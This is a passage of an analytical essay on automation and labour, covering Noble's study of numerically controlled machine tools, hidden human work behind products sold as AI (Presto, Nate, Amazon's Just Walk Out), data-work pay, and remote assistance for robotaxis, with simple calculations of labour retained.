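If Burawoy is right, an employer can leave workers considerable discretion and still get the work done. Andrew Friedman, another critic of Braverman, distinguished "direct control", in which managers supervise workers closely and allow them little discretion, from "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers leeway in the hope that they will use it to benefit the firm.

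These revisions improve on Braverman, but if close supervision and leaving workers alone both count as control, no workplace could be evidence against the theory unless it predicts which of the two managers will choose. Friedman argues that managers grant autonomy when workers resist and coercion reaches its limits. His claim can be tested, because it implies that, other things being equal, workers with a strong union or rare skills should get more say over new machines than workers who are easy to replace.

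### Noble's case: two ways to automate a machine tool

Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), which he later expanded into his book, is the most detailed attempt to show that managerial control shaped a machine's design. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into precise shapes. Skilled machinists traditionally ran them with cranks and levers, judging the cut by eye, ear and touch. After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to run them from a tape.

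The first was record-playback, which GE, the toolmaker Gisholt and some smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947. A machinist cut one part while a recorder stored the machine's movements on tape, and playing back the tape produced copies. The second was numerical control, conceived by John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. He sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

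| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the tape | A machinist, by cutting the first part | A programmer, usually in an office, working from a drawing |
| What the tape holds | The movements of the machine under the machinist's hands | A mathematical description of the cutting path, coded as hundreds or thousands of instructions |
| Correcting errors | The machinist puts them right while making the tape | Someone tries out the finished tape on the machine, then the programmer revises it |
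| The designers' plan for later copies | A less skilled operator loads and unloads the machine | The same |
| Possible shapes | Whatever a machinist or a tracing device can cut | Also shapes too complex for either, with movement along up to five axes |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. GE's engineers promoted record-playback as a way to multiply the work of a few outstanding machinists and hire lower-paid people for the rest, so it would have threatened plenty of jobs too. The difference was that only someone who could machine a part could make the tape for it, and every new part needed a new tape. Some machinists would therefore have kept a central place in production, and their union would have had something to bargain over.

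Industry adopted numerical control, and GE shelved record-playback. Noble says a major reason was that management wanted control. His best evidence comes from the engineers who worked on both systems. One recalled that with numerical control managers could write down what they wanted and there was "no need to get your hands dirty, or argue". Another told him that record-playback left control of speeds, cuts and output with the machinist, whereas numerical control gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have it?" A visitor to a demonstration made the same complaint, saying "Do what I say, not what I do."

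The labour conflict at GE makes these remarks easier to believe. In January 1946, shortly before GE began its automation project, about fifteen thousand members of the electrical workers' union, which was led by machinists, struck the company's plant in Schenectady, New York. At one point foremen and young engineers crawled through a snowy field to get round the pickets. The strike ended with a raise of eighteen and a half cents an hour. Lowell Holmes, who ran the project, remembered that "we didn't go tell the union" about it.

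### Was it cost and precision?

Noble concedes much of the argument that numerical control was the better technology for precise work. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts that required movement along four or five axes at once, and neither a machinist nor a recording of one could make them. Numerical control also promised bigger savings on the jigs and templates that guided manual cutting. But he says such parts were unusual. Noble estimates in *Forces of Production* that machinists could already do more than 90% of metalworking jobs, so the Air Force's needs do not explain why ordinary workshops were never offered the simpler system.

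Record-playback had technical faults. The GE version contained about two hundred electronic tubes, any error in a template was copied onto the tape, and the machine added small errors during both recording and playback. GE's engineers thought they could fix most of the problems, but the money ran out. GE also refused to market the system directly to machine users, because its customers were the toolmakers. These problems could explain why the product failed even if nobody was afraid of machinists.

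The objection is weaker on cost, because numerical control did not succeed early on by being cheap. In 1954 two economists at MIT compared the price of making parts on the numerically controlled machine with quotations from ordinary workshops in New England. The new method cost more for the vast majority of the jobs, mainly because programming was expensive. Their final report nevertheless called it competitive with conventional methods.

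It won with a subsidy from the Air Force, which spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959, and paid for more than a hundred machines in its contractors' factories. Toolmakers would have pursued that money even if they had no opinion about unions. According to Hamilton (1997), British firms began four projects on automatic machine-tool control in the mid-1950s but abandoned all of them when the expected market failed to appear. British managers presumably wanted control over workers as much as American managers did, so if that desire had been enough to sell the machines, there should have been some buyers in Britain.

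So I doubt that managers' desire for control decided which machine was adopted. It seems to have made them like that machine more, and perhaps made them less willing to save the other, but the Air Force's money and its need for five-axis parts would probably have produced the same result anyway. Noble says he stresses the motive because other accounts leave it out, which justifies mentioning it but doesn't show that it was the main cause. The Society for the History of Technology records that his book had a "distinctly polarized reception".

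### What happened on the shop floor

Noble's argument about how companies used the machines is stronger, because here he can compare workplaces with the same equipment.

Managers expected numerical control to let them set pay rates by the running time of the tape, put unskilled people on the machines, and stop workers from choosing their own pace. Noble reports that all three plans largely failed. Drills wander, cutters wear down, and castings spring out of shape when the clamps come off. Somebody had to watch the cut and adjust it, so companies that had put unskilled operators on the machines soon changed their minds.

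The adjustments also gave the operators their power back. Each machine had a dial for slowing the programmed speed, and in many shops Noble found the dials all set to 70 or 80%. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%. Others locked the dials, and then could not produce good parts. Noble criticises Braverman for inferring what numerical control did to machinists from what its promoters wanted it to do.

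In 1984 a businessman named Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote to The New York Review of Books that small workshops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen it work without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought it gave that machinist more of the planning to do. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book in the Review, replied that Kuttner's small shops were not typical, since plants with over a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment. But Fallows also thought Noble had overstated how inevitably automation deskills people. Kuttner's shops suggest that numerical control can enlarge a machinist's job where the owner has no planning department to protect.

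The comparison that most favours Noble is between two factories of similar size, making similar products on the same types of computer-controlled machine. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not allow operators to edit the programs, and often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators edited them routinely, and a programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best". Operators there changed the order of operations, sometimes rewrote the whole program, and saved the corrected tape.

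The machines were alike, so precision cannot explain the difference. Noble attributes it to Kongsberg's union branch, which was one of the strongest in Norway and had an agreed right to take part in decisions about technology, as well as a shop steward whose job was to examine new computer systems. This is what Friedman's version of the theory predicts. But the comparison covers only two factories, and all the Norwegian operators had been trained in programming, while many of the American operators had not.

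### Would managers pay for control?

Most labour-process theorists treat control as a means to profit. Qin and Cheon attribute this view to Friedman and to Richard Edwards, who wrote a history of management methods. Noble goes further, concluding in his book that "production is secondary, power primary" and that employers will not give up power even to improve production.

His evidence is the Pilot Program, an experiment that GE began at Lynn in 1968 because its expensive new machines were idle too often and produced too much scrap. Twenty-one operators and three leaders ran their own area without a foreman, for a 10% bonus. In 1970 GE also let them take over scheduling and paperwork, and output and machine use rose. The union cited a net saving of $190,000, based on figures from the program's own manager.

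In a 1971 memo, uneasy managers at GE headquarters asked about the "long-range implications for delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees", especially in a plant with a union. GE ended the program in 1975, restored the foremen and phased out the bonus. One operator later said the company had learned from the operators how to get the best out of the machines and then kept the gains.

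Noble may be right, but GE maintained that the program had missed its goals, and nobody can check because the company never gave the union figures from before the experiment. Managers had complained throughout about quality and discipline. Even if the program was saving money at Lynn, headquarters could reasonably have feared that the bonus and the demands would spread to other plants and cost more than the program saved. A decision made on those grounds would have been about profit as well as power. I don't see how to separate the two motives here, and the theory doesn't depend on GE having put power ahead of profit.

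### Organise first, automate second

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli has used this tradition to explain where AI comes from. In *AI at Work*, Pasquinelli, Alaimo and Gandini (2024) set out the principle that work has to become "mechanical" in its organisation before a machine can take it over, which they trace back to Adam Smith. On this view, engineers usually copy an existing division of labour rather than start from a scientific discovery and look for a use.

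The best example is the computer. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms for the French state. He had a few mathematicians choose the formulas, a second group turn them into sequences of simple steps, and a large third group only add and subtract. Babbage saw that a machine could do the third group's work and designed his Difference Engine to do it, in effect using de Prony's division of labour as the specification.

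This sequence is less certain than it sounds, because dividing work makes it easier to automate but also reduces the savings from automating it. In the Babbage example, if a skilled worker does the whole job, a machine that takes over the six simple hours saves 6 × $40 = $240. After the employer has divided the job, the same machine saves only 6 × $15 = $90. This may be one reason why people have continued to do so much simple, low-paid work for so long.

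Large language models are harder to reconcile with Pasquinelli's claim that work must be mechanically organised before it can be automated. Phone agents fit the claim, because a company that already makes them follow a script has done much of the preparation for replacing them. But the same models can also draft a legal argument or write a program, and nobody first broke those jobs down into simple tasks for clerks. Pasquinelli could reply that the models learn from the stored results of people's work, which his 2025 lecture treats as a repository of codified knowledge. They do, but this stretches the principle, because collecting what skilled people have written is not the same as reorganising their work into simple steps. If AI takes over unscripted work as readily as scripted work, the claim will be wrong, at least for this technology.

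Pasquinelli also claims that on delivery and taxi platforms the robot replaced the master before the worker, and Minotakis and Faras quote this with approval. Software on these platforms assigns jobs and sets pay, as a dispatcher or manager once did, while people still make the deliveries and drive the taxis. The claim describes the platforms well, but it is an odd argument against replacement because the dispatcher was an employee too.

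### The 2026 restatement, and what the theory predicts

Qin and Cheon wrote their restatement for researchers in human-computer interaction, the branch of computing that studies how people use machines. They searched the field's main publications and found 313 relevant papers on work. They argue that the field has paid close attention to how workers coordinate with one another and much less to relations between workers and owners. They want designers to ask who gains from a more efficient system, and to consider building systems that give planning back to the people who do the work.

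Their version of the theory is more careful than Braverman's in most respects. They accept that the link between technology and deskilling is "neither linear nor deterministic", and that a new machine can require new skills while breaking up old ones. They are less careful when they claim that "labor-saving" machines "rarely save labor". They argue that a machine saves labour per product but not per day, and that competition then forces the firm to sell more products.

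This does not follow, because extra sales make up for the labour saved only if demand is elastic enough, as the earlier example of the $100 product showed. The claim also fits badly with Marx, who thought machines made workers superfluous and that the unemployed then held down everyone else's wages. Machines that saved no labour could not make workers superfluous. Later evidence on the technology Noble studied also counts against the claim. NBER's *Labor Market Effects of Machine Tool Automation* reports that US industries more exposed to computer-controlled machine tools between 1970 and 2010 produced more per hour of work.

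A related, sensible claim is that workers who keep their jobs seldom get the time machines save as leisure, because the employer has bought their hours and can fill them with more work. American car workers made this point when they complained of speed-up after the war. It can be true even if the employer needs fewer workers.

Labour-process theory predicts that, in the support jobs the phone company keeps, decisions about how to handle a call will move from the agent to the software and the people who configure it. The theory also predicts that the company will hire people with less training and pay them less, and that each agent will get through more work in a shift. It does not predict how many of the 500 jobs will go.

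The cleanest test of the theory would repeat Noble's comparison without the Air Force's influence. Companies would choose between two AI systems with the same price and the same results for customers. The first drafts answers that customer-service agents can freely change, and lets them correct its instructions. The second tells agents what to say and reports them when they depart from it. The theory predicts that companies will mostly buy the second, except where agents are organised or hard to replace. If companies with a free choice buy the first just as often, then control is not the reason for their purchases.

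## Human work hidden inside systems sold as automatic

In September 2022 a company called Presto Automation began installing its own voice system at restaurant drive-throughs. When a customer ordered, software turned the speech into text and showed it to a worker, often in the Philippines or India, who entered the order. The software then spoke a confirmation to the customer. This first version could not complete a single order without the worker, yet Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. The account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US agency that polices what companies tell investors. (Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

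Labour-process theorists mostly assume that a machine does what its owner bought it to do, and ask who gains control, while the hidden-work critics doubt that the machine is doing the work. Many of these critics also go beyond cases like Presto's and argue that AI as a whole runs on poorly paid human work and always will. That claim needs separate support, because one company's misleading filings are no evidence for it.

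### From housework to self-service

Critics often cite housework as a precedent. Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of technology, argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household machines left American housewives about as busy as before. The vacuum cleaner and the electric iron made cleaning and ironing easier, but families came to expect cleaner floors and fresher shirts. Housewives also took on work that servants, laundries or other members of the household used to do.

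Later estimates partly support Cowan. The economist Valerie Ramey found in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009) that women of prime working age did only about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900. Their weekly housework fell by another 12 hours by 2005, while men's rose by 13 hours between 1900 and 2005, so much of the work had moved from women to men. A load of washing took far less effort in 1965 than in 1900, but households did more loads. Like the car workers who complained of speed-up, housewives gained little leisure from the time their machines saved.

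Taylor (2018) applied Cowan's lesson to paid work in *The Automation Charade*, an essay for the magazine Logic. Ed Rensi, a former McDonald's chief executive who opposed a $15 minimum wage, had presented the chain's touchscreen kiosks as machines that replaced workers. Taylor saw very little automation in the company's promotional video. Customers entered their own orders, unpaid, while employees stood nearby and carried meals to the tables. The kiosks were her first example of "fauxtomation", which she argued teaches people to think work has no value when nobody pays for it.

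Suppose a cashier and a customer each spend 45 seconds on an order at the counter, and the customer spends 90 seconds on the same order at a kiosk. Each order still takes 90 seconds of human work, but the restaurant no longer pays for any of it. Taylor is right that no machine has taken over the cashier's work, but the cashier may still lose hours, so the example is a poor reason to think jobs are safe.

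The kiosk example also differs from Presto's case because customers know they are using a kiosk. "Fauxtomation" covers both unpaid work by customers and concealed work by employees, but later writers mostly use it for concealed work, as Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks* does.

### People as a software service

Amazon built Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace for small online tasks, to remove duplicates from its own catalogue, and later opened it to other companies. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player inside. Programmers can send tasks to workers much as they send requests to software, and Amazon advertised the service as "artificial artificial intelligence".

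Amazon was never secretive about the workers on its Mechanical Turk platform. Lilly Irani, who helped build a site where those workers rate employers, argues in *The Cultural Work of Microwork* (2015) that hiding them is useful even when nobody is deceived. Programmers who reach workers through code can think of themselves as inventors rather than employers. A start-up that buys labour this way can also look to investors like a software company, whose costs should barely rise as it grows.

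Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri gave this work its popular name in *Ghost Work* (2019). In one of their examples, an Uber driver shaves off his beard, and software can't match his new photograph to the one on file. A worker in India, whom the driver never learns about, has a few moments to decide whether the two pictures show the same man.

Gray and Suri also explain why such work might never run out, which they call the paradox of automation's last mile. When engineers automate one task, they move on to a harder one with its own awkward cases for people to handle. This is a claim about new tasks, like reinstatement in the task model, except that the new jobs are short, badly paid and hidden.

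Antonio Casilli, a French sociologist, has taken the argument furthest. His book *Waiting for Robots* (2025) treats automation as always about to arrive, and WageIndicator's *The myth of automation* summarises his view as being that AI "is and will remain dependent on cheap human labour". Casilli defines labour broadly, including the unpaid clicks of social media users. Under that definition, AI almost inevitably depends on human labour, because people have to produce the data. The more specific claim that AI depends on cheap labour is easier to test.

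### Training, checking and impersonating

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville's *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020) is a more useful guide to the work itself. They interviewed platform workers and companies in France in 2017 and 2018, and analysed 908 answers to a question about the last task a worker had done. They found that people supported AI in the three roles named in the title.

Trainers produce or label data before the system goes into use. Some of the French workers recorded several ways of asking about the weather for a voice assistant. Others drew circles around tomatoes in photographs of salads. One of them, a teacher, guessed that this was for a nutrition app, while another had no idea why anyone would want it. Clients paid a cent or two to have a picture put into a category, less than ten cents to have a box drawn around an object, and a few dollars to have every pixel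 marked.

Verifiers check what a finished system produces. One woman spent six months correcting a virtual assistant's transcriptions of what people said to it. She listened to the recordings, most of them 3 to 15 seconds long, without the speakers' knowledge.

Some workers, called imitators, do the work that customers believe software is doing. An intern at a luxury travel start-up told researchers that the company did no machine learning and that workers in Madagascar produced its supposedly automated recommendations. In other cases, people do only part of the work. In May 2019, people placed up to a quarter of the restaurant calls made through Google's assistant Duplex.

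The same person can fill more than one role. Julie Desk, a French company, sold an assistant that scheduled meetings by email. For the first eight months, the founders answered every message themselves. They then wrote software based on what they had learned. The software eventually handled 80% of requests correctly, but a person still approved every reply before it went out.

Tubaro and colleagues conclude that this work is a permanent part of making AI, since the systems keep needing more data and somebody must always check the results. Their interviews cover only a single period, so they can't establish that the work is permanent. Even within that period, one task had changed because computers had become good at telling dogs from other animals, so clients paid people to mark finer details instead. That fits Gray and Suri's paradox, but it also shows software taking over work that people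 used to do.

Language models have since taken over some of the labelling. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on several kinds of text classification and found it more accurate on most of them, at a small fraction of the cost. However, the researchers needed trained human annotators to decide what counted as accurate, so those annotators were harder to replace than the crowd workers.

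### What data work pays, and how many people do it

Data work is paid human work that produces, labels, checks or corrects the data and outputs of AI systems. For a language model, it includes ranking two answers to the same question, writing a better one, and trying to get the model to produce harmful text.

Pay on the older task platforms was very low. In *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (2018), the ILO reported that workers on five of them averaged $4.43 an hour for time spent on paid tasks. Including unpaid time spent looking for tasks and taking tests, they averaged $3.31, and half earned $2.16 or less.

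Labour Review's *The Human Cost of Training AI* describes AI trainers who can spend an entire day waiting at the computer without pay because they have little control over when work arrives. The platform may not tell them how long a project will last. One man worked for 16 hours, stopping only to eat or use the toilet between tasks.

Nobody knows how many people do data work. Casilli cites about 150 million, close to the bottom of the World Bank's range of 154 million to 435 million in *Working Without Borders* (2023). That range covers online gig workers of every kind, including translators and graphic designers who may never have worked on an AI project. In *How Many Online Workers Are There in the World?*, Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021) counted 163 million registered profiles on freelance platforms. Only about 19 million had ever obtained work, and about 5 million had completed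 ten projects or earned $1,000. The 150 million figure should not be read as the size of a workforce, because estimates can vary by a factor of more than 30 depending on whether they count accounts or people who work regularly, even before data work is separated from other online work.

AI companies have also begun to pay experts to train their models. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general data annotators and said it would hire many more specialist tutors. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and bankers for this work, reported average pay of about $85 an hour that autumn. The experts write difficult problems from their own fields, along with marking schemes for grading a model's answers.

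The change supports Casilli's view that AI companies still depend on people, but $85 an hour isn't cheap labour. It also gives the professionals little reassurance, because a lawyer who writes a marking scheme for contract review is helping to automate that work.

### Deception, disclosed help and one false exposure

Whether using hidden workers is fraud usually depends on what the company told customers or investors. Lawyers call false claims to use AI "AI washing", but people now also use that phrase for blaming layoffs on AI, so "false AI claims" is clearer.

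Presto's misleading claims relied largely on one statistic. It told investors that its system had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but the SEC found that this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff and left out those by the workers abroad. In January 2023 a Presto executive objected that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". This was a slight exaggeration, because speech recognition did some of the work. A version that Presto began testing in June 2023 could complete some orders without human help, but people still entered about 70% of orders.

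The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the securities laws but imposed no fine. The D&O Diary, which covers lawsuits against company directors, quotes a lawyer who was "pretty sure" this was the first such action against a company that files regular public reports.

Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, faces a more serious accusation, criminal fraud. The app was supposed to let customers buy from any online shop with one tap, with AI choosing the size, entering the address and paying. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleged that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors say that Saniger raised more than $40 million partly on claims about the AI and told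 staff to keep the automation rate secret. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported his plea, so these remain allegations.

It is harder to judge how much Amazon's Just Walk Out relied on people. Cameras and sensors in a shop record what customers take, and the system charges them after they leave. The Information reported in 2024 that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, and that more than 1,000 workers in India were involved. Amazon disputed this, saying that staff labelled video to improve the system and checked purchases only in the small minority of visits where the system was unsure. Amazon then removed the system from its larger US grocery shops and offered customers a trolley that totals their shopping as they scan it.

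Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event in October 2024. Vora and Atanasoski (2026), in *AI's AURA*, describe the scene as enacting an old dream of automated labour. Bloomberg soon reported that the robots could walk without outside control, but that Tesla employees had remotely overseen many of their interactions with guests. Such a demonstration is weak evidence of what a robot can do alone, though no shop or factory had handed over any work because of it.

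Some claims that a company's AI is really hidden human workers are false. Builder.ai, a London company that sold app development with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha, collapsed in May 2025, and a story spread around the world that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, a software engineer and journalist, spoke to former employees for *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* (2025) and found no truth in the story. The company did use large numbers of outside programmers to build its customers' apps, but it also had a team developing a real code generator. Bloomberg reported a more ordinary problem, that Builder.ai had cut its 2024 revenue figure from $220 million to about $55 million.

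People believed the story because there had been real cases like it. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that the same company, then called Engineer.ai, was exaggerating its AI. Tubaro and colleagues mention a similar unsupported conclusion. The investment firm MMC Ventures found evidence of AI in about 60% of 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe, and newspapers reported that the other 40% did not use AI. But failing to find evidence of AI from outside a company does not show that people are doing the work instead.

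### Who gets credit for a discovery

One dispute in 2026 concerned work that people had done before the AI system started. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

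In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that a quantum theory of the strong nuclear force's carriers is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026).

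The complaint about the proof is irrelevant to whether AI can do mathematics. Human mathematicians also build on earlier results, and one who fails to cite them has still proved the theorem. Mestre's suspicion, if correct, would matter more to whether AI can replace workers, because biologists would have supplied some of the judgement that Anthropic attributed to the agents.

### Measuring the labour that remains

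Saying that there are "humans in the loop" tells you very little, because there might be one person glancing at every hundredth case or one person typing every order. A simple measure helps:

labour retained = share of cases people handle × time per case ÷ original time per case

Take the later version of Presto's system, in which people entered 70% of orders. Suppose a restaurant worker used to spend 60 seconds on an order and the remote worker spends 30. Then

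70% × 30 ÷ 60 = 35%

The system has removed 65% of the labour, although people still handle most of the orders. When different cases need different kinds of human work, the time for each kind has to be added up separately. Suppose that at a company like Julie Desk, scheduling a meeting by hand takes 180 seconds, approving a correct reply takes 15 and fixing a wrong one takes 120.

| System | Human time per case | Original time | Labour retained |
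|---|---|---|---|
| Drive-through: people enter 70% of orders, at 30 seconds each | 21 seconds | 60 seconds | 35% |
| Scheduling: people approve 80% of replies and correct 20% | 36 seconds | 180 seconds | 20% |
| Checkout: people review 70% of sales, at 20 seconds each | 14 seconds | 180 seconds | 8% |

The shares in the first two rows come from real systems, and the share in the third is The Information's disputed figure for Amazon. All the times are invented. In the last row, a critic could say that people check most of the sales, the company could say that it has automated more than 90% of the work, and both claims would be true.

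The measure counts hours, not wages. As in the Babbage example, a company can save money without saving any labour. Here it uses software to send orders to people abroad who enter them for lower pay, and a local worker still loses the shift.

The measure also leaves out the time of the people who trained the system, which has to be spread over all the cases it handles. If labelling took 100,000 hours and the system handles 10 million orders, training adds 36 seconds to each, more than half of the original minute. If it handles a billion orders, training adds about a third of a second to each. So even a very large training workforce can add almost no time per case in a widely used product, unless the company has to keep retraining the system.

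### Robotaxis and the claim that people will always be needed

Robotaxis are a good test of whether systems sold as automatic will always depend on human work, because people still help the cars years after they began carrying paying passengers, and one operator has published staffing figures.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. When one of its cars can't interpret a situation, it sends a question to a remote assistant and can accept or reject the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the assistants neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which gave over 400,000 rides a week.

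Other companies give their remote workers more control. Workers at the Chinese company Baidu steer, brake and accelerate cars from a support centre in Wuhan, according to Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology. Tesla's workers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Markey's staff questioned seven American companies that operate self-driving vehicles, and all refused to disclose how often people intervene. The staff also learned that half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas. Federal investigators examined an incident in which a Waymo car, acting on wrong information from a remote worker, passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

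The refusals make it impossible to calculate labour retained from the share of cases, but staffing figures get round the problem. Seventy people on duty all week make 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work. Divided among 400,000 rides, that is about 1.8 minutes each, including any time the assistants spend waiting for a question. Waymo's cars cover about ten miles for every ride, counting the miles they drive empty. A human driver averaging 20 miles an hour would need 30 minutes. On that assumption

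labour retained = 1.8 ÷ 30 ≈ 6%

This is far too low for the cars to be remote-controlled taxis in disguise. But it counts only one kind of worker. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a worker at a Waymo depot, where part of the job is dealing with what passengers leave on the back seat. If one depot worker were on duty for every ten cars, which is purely a guess, depots would add about 7.6 minutes to each ride, over four times as much as remote assistance. (Ordinary taxis need cleaning too, so a fair comparison would also add that time to the driver's 30 minutes.)

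Staffing figures for Cruise, a rival that General Motors later closed, differ widely depending on which workers are counted. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per car, while Cruise said it had one remote assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 cars. Gizmodo reported that, according to Cruise's chief executive, the cars received remote help 2–4% of the time, typically once every four or five miles.

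Waymo's ratio in 2026 was one remote assistant to about 43 cars. Comparing this with Cruise's ratio in 2023 suggests that robotaxis need less help than they used to, but the evidence is weak because the companies drove in different places and may not have counted the same duties. Rules also affect the ratio. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs, but have since relaxed the requirement.

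The engineer Philip Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, argues that robotaxis will need human help for the foreseeable future, because even a car that is safe enough will sometimes stop when it can't proceed safely, and somebody then has to get it moving. He is probably right, but this supports only the claim that human hours will not reach zero. The hours per ride could still fall, and the replacement view would hold if they became small.

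Total hours of human work could rise even as hours per ride fall, just as households did more washing once each load became easier. By June, Waymo had 3,500 cars and was providing over 500,000 paid trips a week (Axios, *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*, 2026). By October it had 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 467 assistants on duty. If each car needed half as much help, Waymo would still need about 233, more than three times as many as in February. A critic could cite the growing workforce as proof that the cars will always depend on people, even while an engineer cites the falling ratio as proof of progress.

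For a taxi driver, the more important comparison is between remote-assistance work and driving work. Under the same assumption about speed, Waymo's fleet drove about 200,000 hours a week in February, equivalent to 5,000 full-time jobs, while remote assistance was equivalent to about 294. Human drivers would not have given all those rides, and counting depot jobs would narrow the gap. Still, Casilli could be right that the cars will always need people, and most driving jobs could disappear anyway.

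His claim would be a valid objection to replacement if human work grew as fast as the number of rides. The head of the Chinese operator Pony.ai has said that its ratio of staff to vehicles will not rise significantly as the fleet expands, KrASIA reported. That promise is weaker than it sounds, because a constant ratio still means hiring in step with the fleet. The fairest test would be the number of hours worked per ride, counting everyone who keeps the cars running, including depot staff and contractors. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and that figure has not fallen, the critics will have been right even about driverless cars, where their case should be weakest.

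## The post-war American debate about automation

The word "automation" spread from the Ford Motor Company in the late 1940s, and within a few years many Americans expected machines to eliminate most factory work. This is the best-documented earlier case of the claim that machines will replace workers. The forecasts are now about sixty years old, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

### What Ford meant by it

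D. S. Harder, Ford's vice president of production, used the word "automation" in 1946, according to *The Robot Revolution That Never Came*, Chris Tilly's *Catalyst* review of the labour historian Jason Resnikoff's book *Labor's End*. In April 1947 Harder set up an Automation Department. *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (GilPress, 2013) quotes the historian David Hounshell on the department's instructions, which were to install devices for moving parts from one operation to the next, provided each cost less than $3,000 and paid for itself within a year. A car worker earned slightly less than $3,000 a year, so in practice each device had to eliminate at least one job.

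By the end of the decade, Ford had built a stamping plant in Buffalo, New York, with hundreds of self-regulating machines (CNN, 2015). The word "automation" also referred to a particular kind of equipment, as in the title of a 1952 company photograph, The Henry Ford's *Two-Directional Automation Device at the Ford Motor Company Cleveland Engine Plant*. But Harder spoke of "a new philosophy" of manufacturing, and this broader sense caught on.

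John Diebold, a management theorist, did most to popularise the idea of automation with his 1952 book *Automation*. He extended it from factories to offices. He argued that companies had designed their paperwork around the limits of human clerks, and that the computer would free them from those limits.

Union leaders mostly welcomed automation and asked for a share of the gains. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* quotes a congressional subcommittee as reporting that no witness at its hearings on automation opposed it. Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW), wanted companies to retrain displaced workers and guarantee an annual wage. The Kennedy administration started a national training programme in 1962, and RAND's *On the explosion of automation* (1964) also recommended retraining. On the left, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse hoped that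 automation would free people from having to earn a living.

### The Triple Revolution

The most drastic forecast came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose 26 members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student New Left leaders Todd Gitlin and Tom Hayden. That March, the committee sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three revolutions: in weapons, in human rights and in cybernation, its term for combining computers with self-regulating machines.

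"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum, argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour. Most people could buy things only because they had jobs, so as machines took the jobs, people would be unable to buy what the machines could make, and poverty would persist in a country able to abolish it. Most economists replied that the government could raise demand until everyone had work. The memorandum's signers thought this was becoming harder every year, since national output already had to grow by $30 billion annually just to stop unemployment from rising.

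Their most striking evidence was that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary by Ben Seligman, another signer, has a breakdown for almost the same period that seems to explain the figure. It attributes 46% of the new jobs to government employment, 19% to government purchases from companies, 16% to non-profit institutions and 14% to part-time work, which leaves 5%, or about 215,000. That 5% excludes full-time jobs at private factories if the factories were filling government orders.

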